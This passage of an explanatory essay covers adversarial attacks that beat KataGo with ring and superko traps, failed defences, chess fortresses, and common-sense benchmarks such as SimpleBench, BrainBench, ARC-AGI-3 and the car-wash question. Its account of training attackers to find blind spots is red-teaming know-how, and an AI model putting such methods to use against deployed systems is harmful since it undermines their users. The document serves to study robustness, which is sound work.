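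4. Black can still save the ring and win by a huge margin. Several simple moves would do it, and someone who had played for only a few months might find one. KataGo plays elsewhere.
5. White's move 189 closes the last way out. The ring has too few liberties left and no way to get more, so White can fill them and capture it. Play goes on for another 109 moves, but Black has no chance of recovering.

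In such games, KataGo typically estimates its chances of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, long after the position has become hopeless.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that programs like his have trouble judging groups that loop round and connect to themselves, because such groups are normally very rare. The researchers tested this with pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two. The ring was complete in one position and broken in the other, but this made almost no difference to the game because the same groups were alive or dead and the best moves were the same. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. A player who judged a group by its liberties and its ways of escape would have evaluated both boards the same way.

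Search makes up for some of this. The researchers took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits to an earlier version of the attacker and returned to the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But the final attacker had also trained against deeper search, and it learned to set traps that took longer to close. In five positions from games against this attacker, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits. Search helps when it reaches far enough ahead to include the capture, because until then it relies on evaluations from the same network that misjudges the position.

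### Three attempts at repair

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three ways to fix the weakness. Go should be an easy setting for such a fix, because an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves and people can teach a novice to avoid the trap.

KataGo's developers had already begun the first defence in December 2022. They started a small share of its practice games from positions with rings in them, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits against a network from May 2023. Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks and found the same pattern. In early 2024, Wu added positions from these new attacks to KataGo's training, and Tseng's team trained another attacker, which used a bigger, more oblong ring.

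The second defence alternated between training KataGo and training an attacker. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest attacker, then the attacker trained until it could beat the new KataGo or ran out of its computing budget. The final defender lost only a few percent of its games to attackers it had already played.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, and this seemed a plausible reason for misjudging a large ring. The researchers trained a new Go program around a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program was weaker than KataGo. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits, although it won two of three games against professionals.

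All three defended programs lost to new attackers. The win rates are hard to interpret without knowing how much search the defender used, so the table gives both.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023 network) | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network | The same attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024 network) | Bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
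| Practice from ring positions (December 2023 network) | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Nine-round arms race | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same defender | The same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack retrained against it | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary of the work. The defences had some effect. Several attacks became much less effective when the defender searched more, and attacking required more computing power. In the arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. But the newly trained attacker that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train its opponent.

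Tseng and colleagues conclude that it is easy to defend against any one fixed attack but hard to defend against the next. The new rings differed in size, location and the stones inside them. Human players find these differences subtle and all of the rings about equally easy to deal with, but the programs' practice on one kind did not carry over smoothly to another.

It is uncertain whether today's KataGo still has the weakness. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo's training log records stronger networks since then, the first official release to support transformers in July 2026, and a switch to transformers for self-play that began in late August. According to the log, the new networks are stronger and more efficient, but it includes no test against ring attacks. The 2024 experiment gives little reason to expect that a transformer would solve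 the problem by itself. Two more years of practice from ring positions, if the developers continued it, might have helped more. There is no good reason to consider the weakness fixed until someone tries and fails to train a new attacker that can beat the current network.

### Fortresses in chess

Chess programs also have trouble with fortresses, which are defensive positions that the other side cannot break into, however many extra pieces it has. The physicist Roger Penrose devised a famous example in which White can draw with only a king and four pawns against Black's queen, two rooks and three bishops. Black's queen and rooks are stuck behind a wall of blocked pawns, and the bishops all travel on dark squares, so Black can't make progress if White's king keeps to the light squares. A person sees that nothing can get through, but a program that searches move by move gives Black an enormous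 advantage, and still gives the same advantage a few moves later.

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested how accurately AlphaZero evaluated 53 positions of this sort, including fortresses and variations on Penrose's idea. They used a version retrained on a reduced training budget. Even with a million simulated continuations for each position, it got under 4% right, although they note that people can solve most such puzzles. A fully trained version with a hundred times as much search got about 45%. With 20 minutes per move, Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, got about 32% in version 8 and 57% in version 15. People had composed or collected these positions specifically to fool computers, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a program goes wrong in ordinary games.

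Then Zahavy and colleagues let the reduced AlphaZero start half its practice games from puzzle positions, without telling it the solutions. Its score rose to 96%. The program could have improved just by becoming familiar with those positions, so they also tested it with some held back. After practising on the rest, it solved 88% of the ones it hadn't seen. When it practised on just one of the Penrose positions and then faced a different one, its solve rate was only 12%. Its learning carried over to new positions that resembled the ones it had practised, but not much further.

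Chess programs have probably improved since then. Stockfish's developers report that version 18 evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions" because of changes in its search, but they give no figures. Misjudging a fortress also does less harm than misjudging a ring. A program that overrates its position usually still gets a draw, so the mistake hurts its result only if it gave up a real chance of winning to reach that position.

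### Concepts inside the networks

The best evidence that these programs understand something comes from looking inside them. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), by Thomas McGrath and colleagues, tested whether AlphaZero's network represented concepts that people use to talk about chess, such as material balance and king safety. Nobody had taught it these concepts, but the researchers could detect many of them in the network's internal activity with simple statistical tools, and could see when each one appeared during training.

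In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that were new to people, then taught them to four top grandmasters using example positions with AlphaZero's moves. All four got better at solving positions of that kind. The sample was small, and the test positions illustrated the same concepts the grandmasters had studied. Still, grandmasters seem unlikely to have learned anything from a program that had only memorised moves.

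Neither finding conflicts with the ring. A network can represent king safety well in the positions its games normally produce and still misjudge it in positions they almost never produce. As with the language model Llama-3-8B, the network also may not use all the information researchers can extract from it.

### Did KataGo never have the concept, or have it with a gap?

KataGo may never have understood what makes a group of stones safe, and may instead rely on a large collection of rules of thumb that happen to give the right answer in ordinary games. Or it may understand safety about as well as a strong player does, except when a group forms a ring.

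KataGo does more than remember positions, so the first reading is too harsh if it implies otherwise. Go has around 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, and nearly every serious game soon reaches one that nobody has seen before. KataGo judges most of these better than any professional, so it generalises well. Its fault with rings also seems fairly localised. When Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on complete and broken rings, clear differences first appeared in a few channels of its 26th layer, and training on ring positions changed the same channels.

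KataGo's trouble with rings seems to be more than a gap, which a moderate amount of practice should have filled. A comment on *Go has been un-solved*, a forum post about the attacks, reports that two months of practice with rings produced "a dramatic shift" in KataGo's judgment of many ring positions. Yet more than a year later, KataGo was still losing to new kinds of ring. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that skill at ordinary races between large groups doesn't carry over enough to rings, and that rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn them separately. Rings can also differ in size, number of liberties, or whether the stones inside are alive, so there are a great many kinds, and an attacker needs to find only one that the network gets wrong.

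The developer adds that ordinary races are so varied that professionals who have studied them for a lifetime still find many of them difficult. Human players can still handle rings, because someone who knows that a group dies when it runs out of liberties can count the liberties of a ring as easily as those of any other shape. KataGo appears to have a narrower ability to assess safety, which works extremely well for the shapes its games produce and fails when a group closes into a loop. That is partial understanding, if understanding is judged by whether it carries over to unfamiliar cases. The strongest evidence comes from the pairs of nearly identical boards, where KataGo's evaluation changed with a detail that had almost no bearing on whether the group was safe.

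For the gift attack, "never had the concept" is closer to the truth. In this attack, KataGo lets its opponent capture two stones in a situation where it needs to capture one in return, but Go's superko rule forbids the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo's network trained under such rules and receives an input that marks the moves they make illegal. Yet when the developer changed the version of the superko rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. The rule makes no difference in well over 99% of positions, so training did little to teach the network when it does. The fortress experiments suggest a third possibility, that AlphaZero was able to learn the concept of a fortress but had almost never encountered a position that required it.

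Resisting an attack doesn't prove that a program understands it, either. Halfway through its training, the ring attacker used a cruder trap, which worked well against recent versions of KataGo without search but increasingly badly against a much older and weaker one. The old version didn't seem to notice the danger. When it was far ahead, it played many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some happened to save its stones.

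The comparison between KataGo and people is not quite fair. Nobody has searched for a human champion's weaknesses by playing millions of games against them while keeping them from learning, and such a search might well find one. KataGo also had to play every game with the same network, while a person who lost a ring of stones would watch for rings in later games. These differences count against treating the attacks as proof that KataGo understands nothing, but they don't explain why it missed a danger that someone with a few months' experience might have seen, or why researchers couldn't train it to avoid a mistake that people learn to avoid from a short explanation.

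These weaknesses hardly matter in ordinary games. People had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before they did. Their adversary found it by searching for positions KataGo had never learned to judge, and opponents outside board games can also seek out situations that a system judges poorly.

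## How do current models score on tests of common sense?

People who write common-sense tests for language models work a little like KataGo's attackers, since they look for questions that the models get wrong, but their questions also have to be easy for people. The computer scientist Terry Winograd wrote a famous example in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen. If "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Grammar allows either reading, so a reader has to know something about councils and protests to choose the right one.

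### Winograd's pronouns

In 2011 Hector Levesque, another computer scientist, proposed a test of such pairs, the Winograd Schema Challenge. In one pair, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the program has to identify what is too big. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Both versions mention the same objects, so a program that relies only on which words tend to occur together should do no better than guessing.

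At a contest in 2016, the best program scored 58%, which was not much better than guessing. By 2018, language models had beaten the earlier programs with a simple method. A researcher replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn, and the model calculated which sentence was more probable. In 2019 another group published WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar questions. Paid workers wrote them, and a filtering program removed many that a model could answer from word associations. People scored 94% on WinoGrande, and the best model scored 79%. After training on WinoGrande, a model called RoBERTa scored 90% on the original challenge.

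Other tests from those years followed the same pattern. PIQA has questions about handling physical objects, such as which of two ways to cut a piece of glass is better, and HellaSwag has models choose the sentence that best continues a scene. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) reports that the best models now score close to humans on most tests of this generation.

Few researchers concluded that the models had acquired common sense. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, found that language models do well on the standard tests of coreference but often fail after slight changes that one would expect a person to handle. Coreference is the relation between two expressions for the same thing, such as "Robert" and "he" in "Robert woke up at 9 a.m. before he went to school." Datasets also define coreference differently, and the same models rank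 differently on each.

In one of the papers behind the thesis, *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, Porada and Jackie Cheung found that language models that did well on Winograd questions did relatively poorly on some seemingly easier pronouns in ordinary text. Another experiment tested whether models judge events consistently when the description becomes more general or more specific. For example, a model that accepts that a person can knit a garment should also accept that a grandmother can knit a scarf. The models were inconsistent, but they were of RoBERTa's generation, so this is weak evidence about current models.

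### Ice cubes and boats

Newer tests rely more on misdirection. SimpleBench, for example, has over 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and trick wording. In a well-known one, someone drops a few ice cubes each minute into a pan where an egg is frying. Test-takers get enough numbers to calculate how many cubes went in, then have to say how many whole ones are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The answer is none, because they have melted.

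Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench. OpenAI's o1-preview, a leading model of late 2024, scored 41.7%, and by November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 76.4%. A year later, the SimpleBench website showed a line through its statement that people outperform every tested model, and through the 81.9% score of the previous leader, Claude Fable. Some model has presumably matched the human score since then.

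The uncertain human score weakens this comparison. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* notes that the nine people answered only some of the questions. With so few people, a two-point gap between their score and a model's is almost no evidence that either is better. The researchers also give each model a prompt designed to bring out its best behaviour, which casual chatbot users don't do.

BrainBench consists of 100 questions in 20 categories, with each category built around one kind of trap. In one question, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the owner asks whether to walk or sail there. In another, the internet connection is down and the user asks whether to google a solution or call the provider. Tang tested eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They averaged 66.6%, with scores ranging from 39.7% for GPT-4o to 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, a mode in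 which the model reasons at length before answering. BrainBench has no human score to compare these with.

The models scored highest, at 95.0%, on exponential growth puzzles, such as lily pads that double in number every day. Tang suspects that the training data included many of these classic puzzles. The models scored lowest on two categories, at 40.0% each. One covers physical constraints that the question doesn't state, as with the boat, and the other covers observers who can't see what they are supposed to be looking at.

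The averages understate how well the newer models did because they include GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, both from 2024, which got every question about implicit physical constraints wrong. Without those two, the average in that category rises from 40% to about 53%. Opus 4.6 without extended thinking scored 73% in that category. Overall, the six newer models averaged about 76%, and their makers now offer better ones.

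Each category score also depends on only 15 answers per model. Each category has five questions, and although Tang describes ten runs of each question, the results tables count 300 answers per model, which works out to three runs. Extended thinking lowered GPT-5.4's naive physics score by 26.7 points, a difference of four answers.

Every model got the same three of the 100 questions wrong every time. Tang calls these shared blind spots. They might be, but nobody has given the test to a group of people, so it's also possible that many people would get these questions wrong, or that the official answers are debatable.

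A model can also get a question right once and wrong the next time. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking answered 74% of the BrainBench questions correctly on every run, six points below its average accuracy. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap was 16 points. Google DeepMind released a test of this kind of consistency in November 2026. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) describes it as a set of simple questions that models must answer consistently when testers repeat or slightly vary them.

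The name seems to be a joke about Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions at the limits of expert knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on that exam using tools, according to Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*. A consistency test is overdue, because people who rely on a model for simple tasks care less about its average score than about whether it will give a silly answer this time.

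### Clocks and parked cars

Models do worse when they have to interpret images. In September 2025, ClockBench tested how well they read analogue clocks, including unusual ones. People got about 89% right and the best model about 13%. By the following spring, the AI Index reported a score of about 50% for a leading model. That is fast progress, but still far below the human score.

Humanity's Sixth Sense, a more demanding visual test, appeared in October 2026. According to *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, it consists of questions about 288 still scenes and 234 video clips. Some questions need physical intuition, such as whether a car will fit through a gap between parked cars. Others are social, such as which person in a room has unspoken authority. People scored 93.1%. The best of 25 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%,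 and the median model scored 30.9%.

The article's description of Astra's score as little better than guessing is probably too harsh. It would be true if each question had two possible answers, but then the median model would be scoring far below chance. The gap of almost 40 points is still very large for the best model of its day. The overall scores combine physical questions with social ones, and video with stills, so they don't measure how far physical intuition in particular lags behind.

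Scale Labs, which built the test with a startup called Elorian, examined more than 8,500 wrong answers and attributed 94% to vision and 5% to faulty logic. On that account, the models reasoned well enough but missed the important detail in the scene. But knowing which detail to look for is a large part of common sense, as in the example of the coffee mug. A model that overlooks a glance between two colleagues may have failed to detect it, or may have failed to treat it as relevant. Cropping the images to direct the models' attention hardly helped, which is a little surprising if the models simply couldn't make out small things.

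These scores may soon be out of date too. Fable 5.2 came out a month later and scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics test, compared with 29.8% for Astra, according to Journal du Net. Controlling a robot differs from judging a scene, but both require some grasp of how objects behave.

### Games without instructions

The biggest recent change has been on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small handmade games. ARC Prize, a foundation co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released it in March 2026. Earlier versions used static puzzles, in which a solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 15,154 contest entries scored 24% on the second version's hidden puzzles.

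The third version, ARC-AGI-3, gives the player no instructions or stated goal. The player has to learn what the controls do by trying them, work out from sparse feedback what counts as winning, plan how to get there, and apply the lessons to later levels, which may add new rules. The designers deliberately left out cultural knowledge, so knowing about kitchens or car repairs doesn't help. ARC-AGI-3 therefore tests conceptual understanding and planning more than common sense.

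ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public and says that humans can solve 100% of them. This means that at least two people solved each game, not that an ordinary person would solve them all. The scoring also compares how many actions a model and people need, so a model can make some progress and still score close to zero.

*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, May 2026) covers 160 runs by the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize staff wrote down a winning strategy for each game, used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5's reasoning wasn't visible in the normal set-up, so its explanations came from separate runs in which the testers prompted it to describe what it was doing.

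The most common error was to recognize what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 identified by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never worked out that it should turn the container the right way and then dip it to copy the pattern in the corner.

Both models also mistook the games for ones they had presumably seen in training, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 thought a game about combining keys was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes the model's speculation that "the central object might be the ball". A person might briefly have the same idea, but would probably drop it after seeing that nothing bounced.

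Winning a level could reinforce a mistake. In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that clicking teleported its character. The game was about matching shapes and pushing them, but the first level's layout allowed the wrong approach to work. On the second level, Opus 4.7 clicked on one target after another and never recovered. KataGo had a similar problem on a much larger scale, because it could beat almost all of its opponents despite a faulty way of judging whether a group of stones was safe.

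When the two models failed, Opus tended to settle quickly on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but kept considering others. In a game about mirrored movement, for example, GPT-5.5 identified the reflection but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

### From under 1% to 62.7%

By September, the best official score was more than a hundred times higher than in March.

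| By (2026) | Model | Harness | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, no extra reasoning | Provider Adapter | 96.7% |

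Opus 5's jump may partly reflect practice at this type of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic could have trained the model on similar puzzles without using the real ones. Guanghan Ning, who runs Witness, a private test of interactive puzzles, found that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on that test. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, although Witness can't show what data Anthropic used.

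The harness made at least as much difference. In the Standard harness, a model can write itself notes, but its hidden reasoning doesn't carry over between requests. The Provider Adapter preserves Astra's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations, so Astra can keep using its earlier work. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at full effort.

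Many reports, including TNW's early coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. But Sol had played with the Standard harness, so part of the difference came from the software around the models. The like-for-like figure is 62.7%, still a huge improvement in two months.

The 99.9% score is real, though, and in one respect it is the better measure. People who play these games remember their earlier reasoning, and it seems fair to let a model keep its reasoning too. OpenAI had already complained in July, in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, that the official harness discarded its model's private reasoning after every action. OpenAI had an interest in blaming the harness, but Chollet partly agreed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made specially for the test but accepted general settings that any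 customer can use.

His distinction matters because a special harness can account for much of a system's score. In May, when no model had an official score above 1%, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed outsiders' systems at 38.1% and 63.1%. Those systems played the public demonstration games, which their builders could study beforehand, so their scores aren't comparable with results on hidden games.

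OpenAI's complaint also casts some doubt on the diagnosis from May. If the harness made GPT-5.5 lose its earlier reasoning, that would explain why the model kept reopening questions it had already answered. Its failure would then reflect the test conditions rather than a lack of ability. The harness is a less convincing explanation for the failure of Opus 4.7, which held on to its theories too firmly.

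By September, Astra could do what earlier models had failed to do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of rules and invented a shorthand for its plans. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote separate programs for finding routes, fighting and predicting patrols in a maze with guards. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could solve the games. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median among people who completed the level.

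ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. ARC Prize's games may be unfamiliar at first, but they are closed worlds with fixed rules and definite goals. EconoTimes (2026) still reported the same two figures for Astra at the end of October.

### Questions that models are meant to fail

Models can score low on a new test because of how its questions were chosen. If it keeps only questions that current models find hard, those models will do badly when it is released, however rare such questions are in ordinary life. Epoch AI says that SimpleBench's questions were meant to challenge the models of the time, and Tang collected BrainBench's categories partly from reports of AI failures. Similarly, a test made up of questions that most adults get wrong and every chatbot gets right would record real human weaknesses but give a poor estimate of how often people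 are foolish.

Trick wording makes it harder to infer from a wrong answer that a model lacks common sense, because it catches people too. When psychologists ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, even though they know the ark was Noah's. On SimpleBench, the nine volunteers missed about one question in six.

Many well-known failures come from people trying a question on whatever chatbot is at hand, often a free one. That chatbot's model might be right 40% of the time on BrainBench, or 80%. The cheapest models weren't necessarily the worst. Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model tested, came within six points of the leader, while GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4o Mini. The gap between the two models from 2024 and the newer ones was bigger, so a screenshot of a silly answer means little without the model's name and the date.

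High scores can overstate a model's ability. The questions and answers in a public test can end up in the text that models learn from, and developers can train on similar questions even when the originals stay secret. This is a good reason to distrust a high score on an old test, but it can't fully explain the progress, since models have also improved on hidden games that they had to learn as they played.

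The gaps are also closing faster. Models took about three years after the 2016 contest to beat the Winograd challenge, about two years after o1-preview to reach the human score on SimpleBench, and six months to go from near zero to over 60% on ARC-AGI-3. On written questions of a familiar type, the best models now seem to have about as much common sense as ordinary people. But KataGo's developers also fixed each weakness they were shown, and attackers then found another. The large gap on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a month after Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3, suggests that test writers still have a good number of weaknesses left to find.

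High scores also don't guarantee good sense in ordinary use. In November 2026, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". He found that it solved extremely hard problems but had great trouble working out what the user wanted it to do, a problem he thought models had got past. This is one commentator's impression, not a measurement, but a user's vague request has no answer key, and none of the tests with a published score would have caught the problem he describes.

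## Why does a model that knows a fact fail to use it?

In February 2026, a question similar to BrainBench's boat question spread across social media. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? A Mastodon user had asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The repair-shop question in Metz's article is a version of this puzzle.

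Four days after the Mastodon post, the software company Opper AI published a test of 53 models. On the first try, 42 said to walk. When Opper AI repeated the question, only five got it right every time.

The models seem to know the relevant fact. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times, with the distance changed to 100 metres, and it never recommended driving. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself 95% of the time. The follow-up was a strong hint, but the model couldn't have used it without some idea of what happens at a car wash.

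### Measuring the pull of a short distance

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the distance affects the answer. They used seven models that anyone can download, which let them read the probabilities directly.

1. They wrote six versions of the car wash question, with the car wash 100 metres away. They did the same for a petrol station 50 metres away and for a tyre shop 80 metres away, where the owner needs to replace a flat tyre.
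2. They didn't let the model write an answer. They added the word "Final:" after the question and calculated how probable the model made "WALK" and "DRIVE" as the next word. The score is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second, known as the log-odds. Zero means the two are equally probable, +2.3 means that walking is ten times as probable, and −2.3 means that driving is.
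3. They disguised one cue at a time, either the distance or the purpose of the trip. They replaced it with a blank, with something vaguer, or with something that pointed the other way, such as buying a coffee instead of washing the car.
4. They varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres.
5. They repeated these steps for a trip to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far.

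If a model applied the rule that the car must be at the car wash, its score would stay below zero at every distance and its graph would be flat. If it went mostly by distance, its graph would look like the one for coffee.

| Model | Correct on car wash, petrol and tyres (out of 6 each) | Average score on the car wash question | Average change in score from coffee to car wash | Shortest tested distance at which it preferred driving to the car wash |
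|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0, 1, 1 | +13.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 0, 2, 4 | +4.7 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | 0, 0, 1 | +12.0 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 0, 0, 0 | +5.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0, 0, 0 | +2.2 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0, 0, 0 | +2.3 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6, 6, 4 | −2.4 | −2.5 | 10 m |

None of the graphs was flat. In all seven models, the car wash graph had much the same shape as the coffee graph, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, but was lower. So the purpose of the trip did affect the models' answers. In Qwen3-4B, replacing coffee with a car wash cut the odds of walking by a factor of more than 20,000 on average. But the model's initial bias toward walking short distances was so strong that walking remained about a million times as probable as driving.

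Disguising the cues gave similar results. Every model moved towards driving when the researchers disguised the distance, while disguising the purpose had smaller effects in mixed directions. The size of the difference depended heavily on the replacement wording, so Li and colleagues relied more on the graphs.

GPT-OSS-120B got 16 of the 18 questions right. Li and colleagues argue that it was right for the wrong reason, because its score still fell with distance and it barely preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. A small push would then be enough to make it recommend driving. This judgment is strict. The model preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, so it could be applying the rule and just be more confident at longer distances. But its result on a broader test supports Li and colleagues. It came last of 14 models, with 70.6%, on 142 questions with implicit constraints,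 where models could write out their answers.

Having to answer immediately also handicaps the models. Several of them normally write out some reasoning first, so the log-odds show which answer is most likely without that reasoning, which may differ from the answer the model would give in ordinary use.

### When there is no reason to drive

A model could get the car wash question right just because it tends to answer "drive." Ruling this out requires a question that gives no reason to drive, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card.

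Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions, with the two questions in each pair differing by a few words at most. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the constraint that the object is too heavy to carry. They tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models respected the constraint between 80% and 100% of the time when it applied, but they also acted as if it applied in between 12% and 39% of cases where it didn't. Opus 4.6 almost never missed a real constraint, but in 19 of the 100 pairs it usually still chose the more cautious option after the constraint was removed.

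The models still did worst on questions like the original one, where something has to be at the destination, as a car does at a car wash. They averaged 73% on these questions, compared with 92% or more for other kinds of constraint, and GPT-5.4 scored 47%. One question asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and the models chose driving 46% of the time on average. Two of the ten models had no trouble with any kind of constraint. Li and colleagues collected these answers in July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out, and some models may have learned the viral question from their training text. Testing with pairs of questions reduces that problem, because a model that has memorised "drive" will get the other question in the pair wrong.

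An AI grader can make the same mistake as the models. Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 which constraint each pair was about and had it grade answers to both halves. When the constraint no longer applied, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong.

### Prompts that fix the mistake and prompts that bring it back

Jo came across the car wash question while working on InterviewMate, a program that coaches people through job interviews. InterviewMate answered "drive", while the chatbots Jo tried said "walk". To find out which part of the program's instructions was responsible, Jo ran each combination 20 times on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

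Telling the model that it was an expert adviser made no difference. Giving it facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, raised its score from 0% to 30%. Telling it to state the situation, task, action and result before answering raised the score to 85%, though that instruction contained no facts about cars. Combining the instruction with the facts about the user raised it to 95%, and adding some further background raised it to 100%.

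The "task" step seems to have made the difference by getting the model to write down that the car needed to move. Under the prompt that scored 85%, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones.

The repair mostly failed when it was part of a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo tried the same four steps on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a ten-line prompt, the model got all 20 answers right, then all 100 in a second run. When the steps were part of InterviewMate's full instructions, which had grown to more than 60 lines, it scored 0% with one user profile and 30% with another.

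Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which may push the model to give its conclusion before reasoning. In one case, the model wrote "Short answer: Walk" and then worked through the four steps, correctly noting that the car had to be at the car wash. This case seems not to have been typical, because none of the 20 answers given with the profile that scored 0% mentioned that requirement, either before or after the conclusion. The long prompt also told the model to play a candidate in a job interview, which could have distracted it in other ways.

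Li and colleagues tried four prompts on four models and scored the models' answers to both halves of each pair. Three prompts gave general instructions to think step by step, list the conditions the goal requires, or break the goal into steps. Only one of those 12 combinations of prompt and model produced a statistically reliable improvement, and it was small. The fourth prompt asked the model to imagine that the most prominent object or place was unavailable. In DeepSeek R1, this hardly changed the answers when the constraint applied, but it made the model wrongly apply absent constraints 31 percentage points more often.

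This makes it hard to tell whether the four steps taught the model to notice what a trip requires or just to recommend driving, because Jo never asked about a gift card. It doesn't refute Jo's first result, since Sonnet 4.5 had been getting the car wash question wrong every time and had plenty of room to improve.

### Does the surface cue win, or does the knowledge stay hidden?

One explanation is that the model responds to the most conspicuous part of the question. "Fifty metres" is usually associated with walking, and the purpose of the trip isn't enough to outweigh that association. The graphs support this explanation directly. In the broader test, Li and colleagues also wrote 19 questions with strong, medium and weak versions of the misleading cue. Accuracy was 70% with the strong cue, 76% with the medium one and 84% with the weak one.

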